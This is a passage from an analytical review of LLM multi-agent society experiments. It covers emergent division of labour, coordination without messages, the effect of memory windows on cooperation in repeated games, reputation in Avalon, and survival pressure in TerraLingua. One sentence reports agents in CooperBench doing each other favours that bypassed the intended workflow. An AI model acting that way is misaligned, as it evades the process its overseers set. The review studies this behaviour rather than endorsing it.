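where pᵣ is the share of agents in role r. If six roles are equally common, every pᵣ is 1/6 and H = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. If half the agents farm and the rest divide equally among five other roles, H is 2.16 bits. If everyone farms, H is 0.

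Entropy measures how varied the agents' jobs are at one moment, but not whether agents keep those jobs. It could stay at 2.58 bits even if all 30 agents swapped jobs every minute. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), eight agents without assigned roles used 5,006 different role names because they invented new ones for each task. This isn't a division of labour in the sense *TerraLingua* uses, which requires stable roles. The persistence result in the village therefore matters as much as the entropy.

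Both results have the same problem: the removed module also supplied input to the measure. The prompt that produced each social goal included a summary of what the other agents were doing. Without those summaries, 30 agents with the same traits and the same community goal had very similar prompts, so it's unsurprising that they wrote similar goals. GPT-4o then inferred the roles from those goals alone.

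The same prompt included an instruction to keep the current goal unless the agent had none or had already achieved it, so some of the persistence was instructed. In one published example, a farmer's five successive goals are almost the same sentence about a stable food supply. If the agents without the module had also received this instruction, their goals would probably have persisted too, so the ablation may have changed more than the summaries.

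The agents' actions are better evidence than their stated goals. In the intact villages, farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards crafted fences, so the stated goals did guide behaviour. But *Project Sid* gives this breakdown only for agents with the module. We would need the same action counts from the villages without it to tell whether labour itself became less divided.

The experimenters also supplied much of the content of the roles. Every agent's memory contained the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the town hall. Scouts and strategists appeared when the community goal was a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when it was an artistic village. *Project Sid* lists its agents' lack of innate drives as a limitation. At most, then, the module was necessary for distinct and lasting stated roles in a village where the prompt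 had already suggested possible jobs.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, removed similar components and found that specialisation survived. Each of their 18 agents belonged to one of two families or to neither, and the agents produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. The full agents had modules for reading others' emotions, judging them morally and tracking how close they were. With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, removing these modules left the specialisation score at 0.833 but reduced the share of work proposals that crossed family lines from 10.3% to 1.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.971 with the modules and 0.979 without them, and the share of cross-family proposals fell from 6.9% to 0.7% when they were removed.

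These results suggest that relationships depend on a picture of the other agents, but they are only weak evidence that specialisation doesn't. The specialisation score measures how well an agent's skills match its own preferences, so a village of identical agents could get a perfect score. Ji and colleagues also print exactly the same figures for GPT-4o-mini as for DeepSeek-V3, which is probably a copying error. The finding on cross-family proposals is more informative because it concerns what agents do with one another.

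### A tax law and its controls

*Project Sid* also includes an experiment on rules. Twenty-five ordinary agents lived under a law that required them to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest at each tax season. Three influencers campaigned for or against taxes. Halfway through each 20-minute simulation, a revised law based on the agents' comments and votes took effect. Each condition had four simulations.

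The agents paid about 20% at first. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the revised law set the tax at 5–10% and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The experimenters had written the 5–10% range into an anti-tax influencer's prompt (the rate "should be around 5-10%"), and they also provided the original law and the voting procedure.

As a control, Ahn and colleagues let the campaign proceed but froze the law, and payments stayed constant. This suggests that the influencers changed behaviour by changing the law, and that persuasion alone had little effect on what agents paid.

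In the other control, the experimenters used a "baseline" agent, and payments rose after the revision whichever side the influencers were on. Ahn and colleagues infer that specific modules were necessary for influence to spread. But the baseline had only memory, skill execution and the central decision module. It lacked the social, goal and grounding modules, so the absence of any one of them, or some combination, could explain the result. The control is therefore very weak evidence about whether agents need a picture of one another.

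The largest simulation doesn't show whether agents need a picture of one another either. Ahn and colleagues tracked fashions and a parody religion through a society of 500 agents, but they analysed one run and didn't remove any part of the agents to test whether it was needed. They also counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, which would include an agent that used those words to mock the priests.

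### A guessing game without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) varied the agents' instructions but not their architecture. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't talk or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

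Suppose the hidden number is 247. If all ten agents guess 24, the total is 240, which is too low. If they all move to 25, the total is 250, which is too high. Identical agents can alternate between these two guesses forever, but seven guesses of 25 and three of 24 give 247. To reach the number, some agents have to guess differently from the others without seeing what each of them guessed.

Riedl randomised groups to three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each:

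- The plain instructions explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona instructions added a different invented character for each agent.
- The third set kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement the group.

The measure of coordination uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Vₜ be the group's error in round t (its total minus the hidden number), and let Xₖ,ₜ be the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the hidden number. Riedl computes

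S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's guess, taken alone, predicts that next error. If the first term is 0.6 bits and each of the ten agents contributes 0.02 bits, S is 0.4, so the group's present error carries information about the next one that the individual guesses don't. If the agents all guess alike and each contributes 0.1 bits, S is −0.4 with the same first term. A negative S can therefore result from agents duplicating one another, and doesn't rule out coordination.

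S was positive in pooled tests under all three instructions, including the plain ones. The evidence from individual groups is weaker. Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

A second measure distinguished the instructions better. It is the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the group's next error:

I₃ = I((Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ); Vₜ₊₁)

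Riedl took the median over all possible trios and subtracted the value expected from shuffled data. The result was around zero with the plain and persona instructions and clearly positive with the third set. With the third set, more groups also had agents that differed consistently from one another, for instance because one always guessed high. Telling agents to think about the others evidently changed how they coordinated. But the same instruction also suggested complementary roles, so we can't say how much of the effect came from thinking about others.

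No set of instructions led the GPT-4.1 groups to solve the game significantly more often than the others did. Riedl repeated the experiment with other models, using 100 groups per condition. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly failed under every set of instructions. For the rest, the table shows results for the plain, persona and third sets of instructions in that order, separated by arrows.

| Model | Groups that solved the game (%) | Groups whose agents differed detectably (%) |
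|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 → 59 → 61 | 68 → 77 → 86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 → 75 → 71 | 64 → 77 → 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 → 71 → 58 | 89 → 94 → 97 |

Personas helped all three models, while the extra instruction to think about others made the agents more different without reliably improving success. That instruction is not necessary for solving this game, since about half the groups or more succeeded without it. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

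### Something has to make the agents differ

A picture of the other agents can even be useless if everyone has the same one. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents repeatedly chose A or B, and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. An agent that ignores its partner might pick A. An agent that predicts this picks B, and the pair scores the maximum of 75. But if both agents predict that the other will pick A, both pick B and score nothing. When each agent could see only its partner's last move, pairs in which one agent reasoned one level deeper than the other always scored 75, and pairs that reasoned at the same level always scored 0.

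Randomness can separate identical agents some of the time. In preliminary runs, Riedl found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of solving the guessing game by about 50%. There is a limit to how far this can go, however. *Theory of Scene* gives a proof for agents that draw independently from the same distribution over targets. If two such agents must pick different targets out of eight, they succeed with probability at most 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. Clearing all eight targets in four steps, two at a time, has probability at most

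7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

This holds for any model and any shared prompt. To divide the targets reliably without wasted steps, the agents need different distributions, so they must differ in some way, such as by label, persona or history.

An agent's picture of another agent need not be a prediction of what that agent will do. In *Theory of Scene*, pairs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agents, one labelled Leader and the other Follower, had ten steps to divide eight targets, over 150 episodes per method. Agents that predicted their teammate's choice and responded to it succeeded in 72.7% of episodes. Agents that instead used the task and their own label to work out which targets were theirs succeeded in 99.3%, and in 98.7% when the experimenters hid the teammate's past actions. Agents with labels but no method for using them completed no episodes at temperature 0. The successful prompt instructed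 agents to work out a division and take the part their label indicated, so it supplied much of the solution.

Differences between agents can also develop during a run or during training. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) started ten agents without predefined personalities, and distinct personalities emerged as the agents exchanged messages. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents learned a game in which some must clean a river for apples to grow. Each agent had its own small set of trained weights, and none had a role label. Three ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. This division of labour is more convincing than roles inferred from written goals because it appears in the agents' actions. With the same training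 recipe, agents in a cooking game earned high rewards without coordinating, because each could reach everything it needed.

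## Memory: how much, and of what

An agent that cooperates for the sake of later rounds relies on others to react to its current choice. They can react only if they receive some information about that choice. In most experiments, they receive it because the program copies past rounds into the prompt. The number of rounds it copies is called the memory window.

### What a threat requires

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma for two players. Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that both players follow an unforgiving rule, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever.

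Round t takes place with probability δᵗ⁻¹, so a player that always cooperates expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player that defects now gets 5 points this round and 1 point in every later round, so it expects

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both options are worth 6 points. At 0.99, cooperating is worth 300 points and defecting 104.

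This threat fails if the partner has no memory. Its choice can't depend on what happened before, so it cooperates with some probability q whether or not the other player has just defected. Defecting gains 2 points when the partner cooperates and 1 point when it doesn't, which averages 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q points, and loses nothing later. Reciprocity in this game therefore requires memory, but cooperation doesn't, because two agents inclined to cooperate anyway will earn 3 points each in every round.

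Reciprocity needs very little memory. An agent that cooperates if both players cooperated last round, and defects otherwise, carries out the same permanent threat while remembering only one round. But language models sample their output, so an agent will sometimes defect for no good reason, and under this rule one such defection ends cooperation permanently. Lasting cooperation therefore also requires some forgiveness, and it is less clear how longer memory affects it. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, review earlier mathematical models and find that their results disagree. Longer memory stabilised reciprocity in some models and trapped agents in cycles of punishment in others, while in others still an intermediate length worked best.

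The environment can also substitute for memory. In the woodlot, if one of the five agents cuts 20 trees instead of 10, only 80 trees are standing the next month. An agent with no memory can see that number, infer that somebody overcut, and respond by cutting 20 itself. If all five agents do this, the woodlot is gone, and the agent that overcut has collected about 36 trees over the year instead of 120. So agents here can threaten one another without remembering anything, though they can't tell which of them overcut.

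*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, compares agents with and without memory, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Four low-cost models, including GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, played 20 rounds against a script that always defected, with three runs for each combination of model and settings. Agents that could see the history all cooperated in the first round, and almost none did in the second. Agents that couldn't see it kept cooperating 25% to 42% of the time until the end. Cooperating against this script earned nothing, so the lower cooperation rate of the agents with memory was a sign that they were using it.

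That comparison is flawed because the two groups' prompts must have differed in something besides memory. No agent has any history in the first round, so the groups should have behaved alike then, but one cooperated 100% of the time and the other less than half the time. Even so, the memoryless agents failed to react, as the theory predicts.

### Nine memory windows

*The Memory Curse*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, tested a much wider range of windows: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and played four games for 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the main experiment, all agents in a run had the same model and window. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told agents to maximise their long-run total.

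- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players earned 200 points each for mutual cooperation, 100 each for mutual defection, and 300 for defecting alone.
- In the **public goods game**, three players each kept one point or put it into a pool, which the program multiplied by 1.5 and split equally.
- In the **traveller's dilemma**, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and the program moved 2 points from the higher claimant to the lower one. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
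- In the **trust game**, two players earned 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, and one of them could earn 20 by defecting alone.

The calculation above gives minimum continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625 for these games. All are far below 0.99, so purely selfish agents with a window of one could sustain cooperation in every game.

The table gives cooperation rates in per cent at windows of 0, 2 and 80 rounds, separated by arrows. Agents wrote out their reasoning before each choice.

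| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 82 → 97 → 85 | 66 → 75 → 50 | 18 → 25 → 17 | 15 → 38 → 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 → 100 → 100 | 8 → 74 → 53 | 19 → 70 → 35 | 1 → 51 → 10 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54 → 100 → 100 | 4 → 83 → 46 | 35 → 99 → 100 | 2 → 45 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 92 → 21 | 4 → 44 → 5 | 21 → 42 → 3 | 3 → 29 → 3 |
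| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37 → 100 → 100 | 11 → 99 → 98 | 26 → 89 → 8 | 5 → 98 → 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 → 100 → 100 | 3 → 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 51 → 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 75 → 4 | 2 → 93 → 13 | 3 → 93 → 7 |

Two rounds of memory produced more cooperation than none in all 28 combinations of model and game, but adding more memory often reduced cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues classify 18 combinations as suffering from the "memory curse", in which cooperation declines as the memory window grows. They call the other ten immune, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation dipped to about 90% in the trust game at a window of 10. Whether a model is immune can depend on the game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at every window from 1 to 80, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games.

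Individual runs sometimes differed widely from these averages. With a window of 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three runs. A spread that wide means the model cooperated almost always in one run and hardly ever in the other two.

The step from no memory to one round was also less reliable than the theory suggests. Gemma-3-12B never cooperated in the public goods game with a window of one, but did so 74% of the time with a window of two. Agents that see only the last round, and copy it, can't recover from a bad start. With a window of one, Llama-4-Scout-17B's agents did well in the traveller's dilemma even though they cooperated in 0.4% of choices. They earned 4.0 points a round, so they had settled on claims of 4, which is nearly the best outcome but counts as not cooperating.

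### Cooperation with no history

Memory is not necessary for cooperation in general, since some models cooperated often with no history (the first number in each cell of the table). Without history, Mistral-7B cooperated in 81.7% of choices in the prisoner's dilemma and 65.6% in the public goods game, and Llama-3.3-70B made the cooperative claim 96.0% of the time in the traveller's dilemma. Only Gemma-3-12B had a rate close to zero in the prisoner's dilemma without history.

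According to a footnote to the published table, the 500 rounds are effectively separate one-off games when agents have no history. The spread reported for this condition therefore measures variation across rounds, not runs, and its small values don't show that the result would repeat in another run. The published prompt also told agents that the other player would see their action in future rounds. If the memoryless agents were also told this, it was false for them, and some may have cooperated to protect a reputation that didn't exist. So we can't attribute all of their cooperation to inclination.

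Whether memory looks necessary also depends on written reasoning. When Liu, Li and colleagues told agents to output only an action, all seven models cooperated at least 87% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with no history. The same instruction raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the public goods game from 3% to 100%. So for that model and game, memory is close to necessary if the agents reason in writing and makes no difference if they don't. Li and Shirado similarly found that written reasoning made GPT-4o less generous in one-off games.

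The trust game gives the best evidence that memory can be necessary. With no history, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time, with or without written reasoning. With a history window of two and written reasoning, cooperation rates ranged from 29% to 98%. Five of the seven models reached no more than 51%, but GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from around 5% or less to over 90%.

### Length or content

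A longer window lengthens the prompt, which could confuse a model, and also keeps old defections in view. To separate these effects in the trust game, Liu, Li and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. They ran five models three times each at every setting. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

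| Model | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented rounds and the last 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |

The record stayed the same length, so its length can't explain the recovery. The effect faded as more of the real history was restored. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, the figures were down to about 11% for Gemma-3-12B and 12% for Llama-4-Scout-17B.

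All five models cooperated more with the invented records than with a plain window of two, so a long record of good behaviour seems to encourage cooperation beyond the effect of removing bad news. The experiment shows that content matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out some effect of length. Testing that would require padding the prompt with neutral material.

A variant of the experiment using the traveller's dilemma supports the view that the content of memory matters. The invented history mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds of full defection, in proportions based on actual play. When only the last two rounds in memory were real, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative invented history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 52% to 29%. Gemma-3-12B's hardly changed, and both Llama models stayed at or near 100%, so not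 every model is sensitive to old defections in this game.

After 14 rounds against the defecting script, Monoli and colleagues deleted the records of its defections instead of adding invented favourable records. Cooperation didn't recover. Among agents with memory, it fell by 4 points after the deletion and by 10 points in the control setting. However, the two settings also differed by 5 points among agents without memory, which had no history to delete, so differences of this size may be noise.

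These results are consistent with the recovery in the trust game. The script kept defecting after the deletion, so the agents got new evidence against it every round. Some of Monoli and colleagues' agents also wrote reflections, which stayed in the prompt after the records were deleted. Cooperation then fell by 9 points among agents with reflections and by 1 point among those without. With so few runs, this difference is only suggestive. But an agent's own notes are also a form of memory, and a judgement recorded in them remains after the evidence for it is deleted.

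### One long memory among short ones

If long memory makes agents unforgiving, an agent with a long window should cooperate less than a partner with a short one in the same game. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this pairing in the trust game, giving one agent a window of two and the other a window of 80. In all five models tested, the agent with the short window cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the cooperation rate was 32% for the agent with the short window and 4% for the agent with the long one.

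Both agents are in the same run, so the gap can't be due to one group starting worse off than another. But the roles in this game have different payoffs, and the published results cover only pairs in which the first player had the short window. Some of the gap could come from the role, and swapping the windows would show whether it does.

They also mixed windows in the three-player public goods game. The figures are group cooperation rates in per cent.

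| Model | All short | One long | Two long | All long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 62 | 56 | 51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65 | 59 | 61 | 51 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 83 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 28 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu, Li and colleagues describe distrust as contagious, with a single long-memory agent making its partners less cooperative. This fits the results for Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, but not those for Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose groups cooperated well as long as one member had a short memory window. One forgiving agent may have been enough to stop the others from settling into defection, though this model's rates varied a lot between runs.

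### What agents do with the record

Whether remembered defections lower cooperation depends on how the model responds to them. In one Gemma-3-12B run of the trust game with a window of two, an agent switched to cooperation in round 3 to try to break a pattern of defection. With a window of 80, an agent on the same model noted in round 256 that its partner always defected and decided to keep mirroring it. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning degraded further, and by round 500 of a public goods game, one agent's entire written reasoning was a copy of the previous round's record.

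Liu, Li and colleagues counted words in 378,000 passages of agents' written reasoning. With a memory window of 80 rather than 2, agents used defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" about as often, but they used cooperative words less often (57% less for GPT-OSS-20B). They conclude that long memory erodes cooperative intent without making agents more paranoid. The causation could also run the other way, since agents in a group that has stopped cooperating have less cooperation to write about.

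Fine-tuning provides better evidence because it intervenes on the model's reasoning. Mistral-7B fine-tuned on forward-looking passages cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game at every memory window from 2 to 80. The original model's cooperation fell as the window grew, from 97% to 85% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 75% to 50% in the public goods game. So a long record need not damage cooperation. The fine-tuned model was less stable in the traveller's dilemma, where between 12% and 25% of runs at some windows collapsed into undercutting.

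The training may have made this model more inclined to cooperate, so it is unclear whether the model uses its memory well or ignores it. Games against a partner that always defects would help distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that uses its memory to reciprocate should stop cooperating.

Removing written reasoning raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points on average across all 28 combinations of model and game, but some increases were much larger. With a window of 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the trust game when it reasoned in writing and 100% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 8% to 85% in the traveller's dilemma, and Gemma-3-12B from 35% to 100%. Liu, Li and colleagues selected these examples by taking the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. The average reduction across the seven cases selected this way was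 47 points.

Reasoning helped in four combinations. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time in the public goods game with written reasoning and never without it. The decline does not require written reasoning, however. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% to 2% as the window grew from 2 to 80. But that model was trained to reason before answering, so it may have reasoned even when told to output only an action.

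### Where the sensitivity comes from

Differences in how models respond to the same record may come from their training. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open-weight models. The first, the base version, was trained only to continue text, the second was also trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, under 84 sets of payoffs and with memory windows of 2 and 40.

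Across the six games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option, the longer window lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points after training on demonstrations, and 11 points after the further training. In five of the seven base models, cooperation rose with the longer window. Since the three versions of each model share a starting point, this is fairly strong evidence that later training contributes to the memory curse, and that most of the change happens during training on demonstrations.

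The training did not necessarily make the models vindictive. The base versions also reacted weakly to other parts of the prompt. As the private cost of contributing a point in the public goods game rose from 0.2 to 0.6 across the payoff settings, the base versions' cooperation rate fell only from 60% to 57%. After training on demonstrations, the rate fell from 43% to 34% across the same settings. An agent that chose at random would contribute half the time, so the base versions may have escaped the curse mainly because the payoffs and the record had little effect on their choices. If so, training a model to use its prompt would make it more sensitive to both good and bad histories.

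### Agents that can walk away

Agents in these games cannot change partners, but Hishiki and colleagues let them do so by moving. One hundred agents on a flat surface played the prisoner's dilemma for 500 steps with every agent within a certain distance. Payoffs were higher between agents that stood closer together. At each step, an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, so it could approach some neighbours and leave others. Each agent had randomly drawn personality scores, and its prompt could include its last 0, 1, 2 or 3 interactions with each neighbour. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

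With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cooperation rate was 90% when agents had no interaction history, and it fell to 26%, 14% and 8% with history lengths of one, two and three. With no history, agents gathered into large, stable clusters of cooperators and had about 18 neighbours on average. With a history of one, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed. With a history of three, the agents scattered and had between two and three neighbours on average.

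"No memory" means something different here than in *The Memory Curse*, where the first rounds of memory always helped. This may be why the two findings seem opposed. Here, the program still told every agent whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting. An agent could therefore respond to its neighbours' latest choices with no history in its prompt, which makes this setting closer to a window of one than a window of zero. Hishiki and colleagues' results show the effect of adding to that information, but not whether agents can cooperate without any.

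The first drop is surprisingly large, given that one past interaction adds only the time, the two choices and the agent's payoff. An agent that can already see a neighbour defecting may react more strongly when the prompt also lists the points it lost to that neighbour. Showing agents past choices without payoffs could test this explanation.

The first version of the paper also reported the opposite effect in Gemma 3 4B, with cooperation rising from 28% with no history to 77% with a history of three. If confirmed, this would mean that the choice of model can reverse the effect of memory. The revised version omits the Gemma experiments, which need further validation according to a footnote, so they shouldn't count as evidence for now. The revision adds three runs per setting with Gemini agents that had no personality scores. Their cooperation rate fell from 96% to 51% as memory grew, so personalities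 aren't necessary for the decline but may make it steeper.

Other evidence also suggests that the effect of history depends on the model. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often agents in *CooperBench* did one another favours that bypassed the intended workflow, with 20 runs per condition. When agents had full interaction history instead of none, the rate rose from 71% to 87.5% for a Gemini model, fell slightly for a GPT model and barely changed for a DeepSeek model. Doing a favour differs from cooperating in a social dilemma, but these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that remembering more makes agents less cooperative.

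### Reputations in a game of deception

Agents might remember each other's character as well as moves and payoffs. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied such memories in GPT-5.1 agents playing Avalon, a game in which a good majority tries to complete missions and a secret evil minority tries to sabotage them. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, everyone discusses it and votes, and evil members of an approved team can make the mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil, and the evil side can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is.

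After each game, the program revealed all the roles. Each agent then wrote an assessment of its own play and a comment on every other player. In later games, its prompt included its last three self-assessments and its accumulated comments on the others. Five agents played 50 games in a row this way and cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions.

Ellawela counted positive descriptions of players, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", up to game 20, then looked at who joined the approved teams in games 21 to 50. The two players with the best reputations had 150 places between them, 46% more than the 103 of the two with the worst. The difference was 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves.

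This suggests that reputations influenced the agents' choices, but the evidence comes from a single tournament and compares only two players with two others. The players' names stayed the same throughout, and GPT-5.1 might favour Alice and Diana even without memory, because of their names or their positions in a list. A tournament with the same names but no memory would show how large any such preference is.

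Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten players, but reports only which side won. The evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. Memory may have helped the good players, but chance could easily produce a gap of eight games.

The reputations are also weaker evidence of social insight than they seem. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. They already knew Bob's role when they wrote this, so they may just have been describing good players in nicer words. The program also assigned roles at random, so a player's past roles could not help predict the next one. Some agents noticed this, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that relying on past games "can be a trap".

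### What "memory is needed" can mean

Reputations, like institutions, depend almost by definition on some record of the past. The useful questions are whether agents build reputations from the records they have, whether those reputations change their behaviour, and whether they must be stored in private memories or a public record. In the woodlot, a rule written on the gate could survive even if every agent forgot agreeing to it.

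Agents without memory can agree on a convention if they share a bias, but agents that start out disagreeing need some trace of earlier encounters to converge, which can be as little as the last word a partner used. Suppose two agents without memory each draw a word from the same list, with probability pᵢ for word i. They match with probability Σ pᵢ². This is 10% if there are ten equally likely words, and about 81% if the model picks one of the ten 90% of the time and the others equally often. In both cases, the probability stays the same however many times the agents meet.

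A division of labour requires an agent to keep doing the same job, but the agent doesn't have to remember what that job is. A fixed label with instructions for using it can be enough, as it was for the Leader and Follower pairs in *Theory of Scene*. A pickaxe in the agent's inventory might also be enough. Memory matters more when agents start out identical, because different experiences can make them diverge only if something preserves those experiences until the next decision.

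## Goals, survival pressure and scarcity

An agent that can predict what others will do, and remember what they did, also needs a reason to choose one action over another. Experimenters often supply one by writing a goal into the prompt. But agents without a stated goal still look for food, greet one another and have children, so their reasons must come from somewhere else.

### Where an agent's reasons come from

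The woodlot prompt might give each agent a stated goal, such as collecting as much timber as it can. The program might also build a consequence into the world by making every agent burn five trees a month to keep warm and removing any agent that runs out. The model also has tendencies from its training, such as offering to share when somebody asks for help, and it may show these without either the goal or the consequence.

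Deleting the sentence about timber leaves the cold and the model's training in place, and either could still motivate the agents. If they carry on as before, the sentence was unnecessary in that world with that model, but collective behaviour may still need some motivation.

Consequences can influence a population through planning and selection. If the prompt mentions the cold, the model can plan for it. But the program also removes agents that run out of wood, even if they didn't know about the danger. After a year, most of the remaining agents will have cut enough wood, for whatever reason. If they have children that resemble them, the effect builds up over generations. The survivors may look as though they were trying to stay alive when the program had only removed the others.

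Points in a game are a weaker kind of consequence, because in most of the social dilemmas described so far, nothing happens to an agent that scores badly. Points matter only if the prompt includes an instruction to earn them or the model tries to earn them without one. The donor game was an exception, because Vallinder and Hughes replaced the poorer half of each generation.

Trained tendencies are the hardest to remove. An experimenter can compare different models, or replace a word with one that has different associations for the model but makes no difference to the program, such as "bar" with "library".

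### A world with hunger, old age and children

*TerraLingua*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, varied the agents' stated goal in a world where they could die. Each run started with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all running on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. An agent began with 50 units of energy, lost one at every step and gained more by moving onto food. It died when its energy ran out, or after 100 steps at the latest.

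Agents could talk to their neighbours, give them energy, take energy from them, or spend energy on having a child. They could also write shared records, which were short texts that others could read, edit, carry off or destroy. A run ended when the last agent died or after 3,000 steps.

In the core setting, food was scarce and concentrated in particular places. Each agent had numerical personality traits, and saw only the current step, its last action and a short note it had written to itself. Its prompt ended with a paragraph saying it had no set goal and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else it liked. The researchers compared this with seven other settings, using five runs for each. The table gives averages for six of the eight settings.

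| Setting | Difference from core | Population lifespan (steps) | Records per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No stated motivation | No closing paragraph | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative prompt | Closing paragraph urged agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Unreadable records | Agents could write records but never see them again | 2,251 | 3.29 |
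| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food, and agents saw the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |

Of the other two settings, one removed the personality traits and the other deducted 10 units of energy, a fifth of an agent's starting energy, for each record. Populations facing the deduction died out quickly. Without personality traits, agents still wrote records as complex as those in the core setting (both scored 0.68 on a combined measure of vocabulary, predictability and sentence structure). They also built on earlier records, although few records became hubs that many later ones drew on.

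Populations lasted almost as long without the closing paragraph as with it. No agent lives beyond 100 steps, so a population that lasts 1,590 steps must span at least 16 lifetimes. The agents evidently kept eating and reproducing without the paragraph.

But the prompt still contained other motivation. It described each agent as an "autonomous living being" that would die at zero energy and whose traits determined how it acted. One trait was fertility. A high score meant a "strong reproductive drive", and every founding agent scored between 0.5 and the maximum of 1. The setting without personality traits removed this drive but kept the closing paragraph. No setting removed both, so we don't know how these populations would have fared with only the rules of the world and the model's training.

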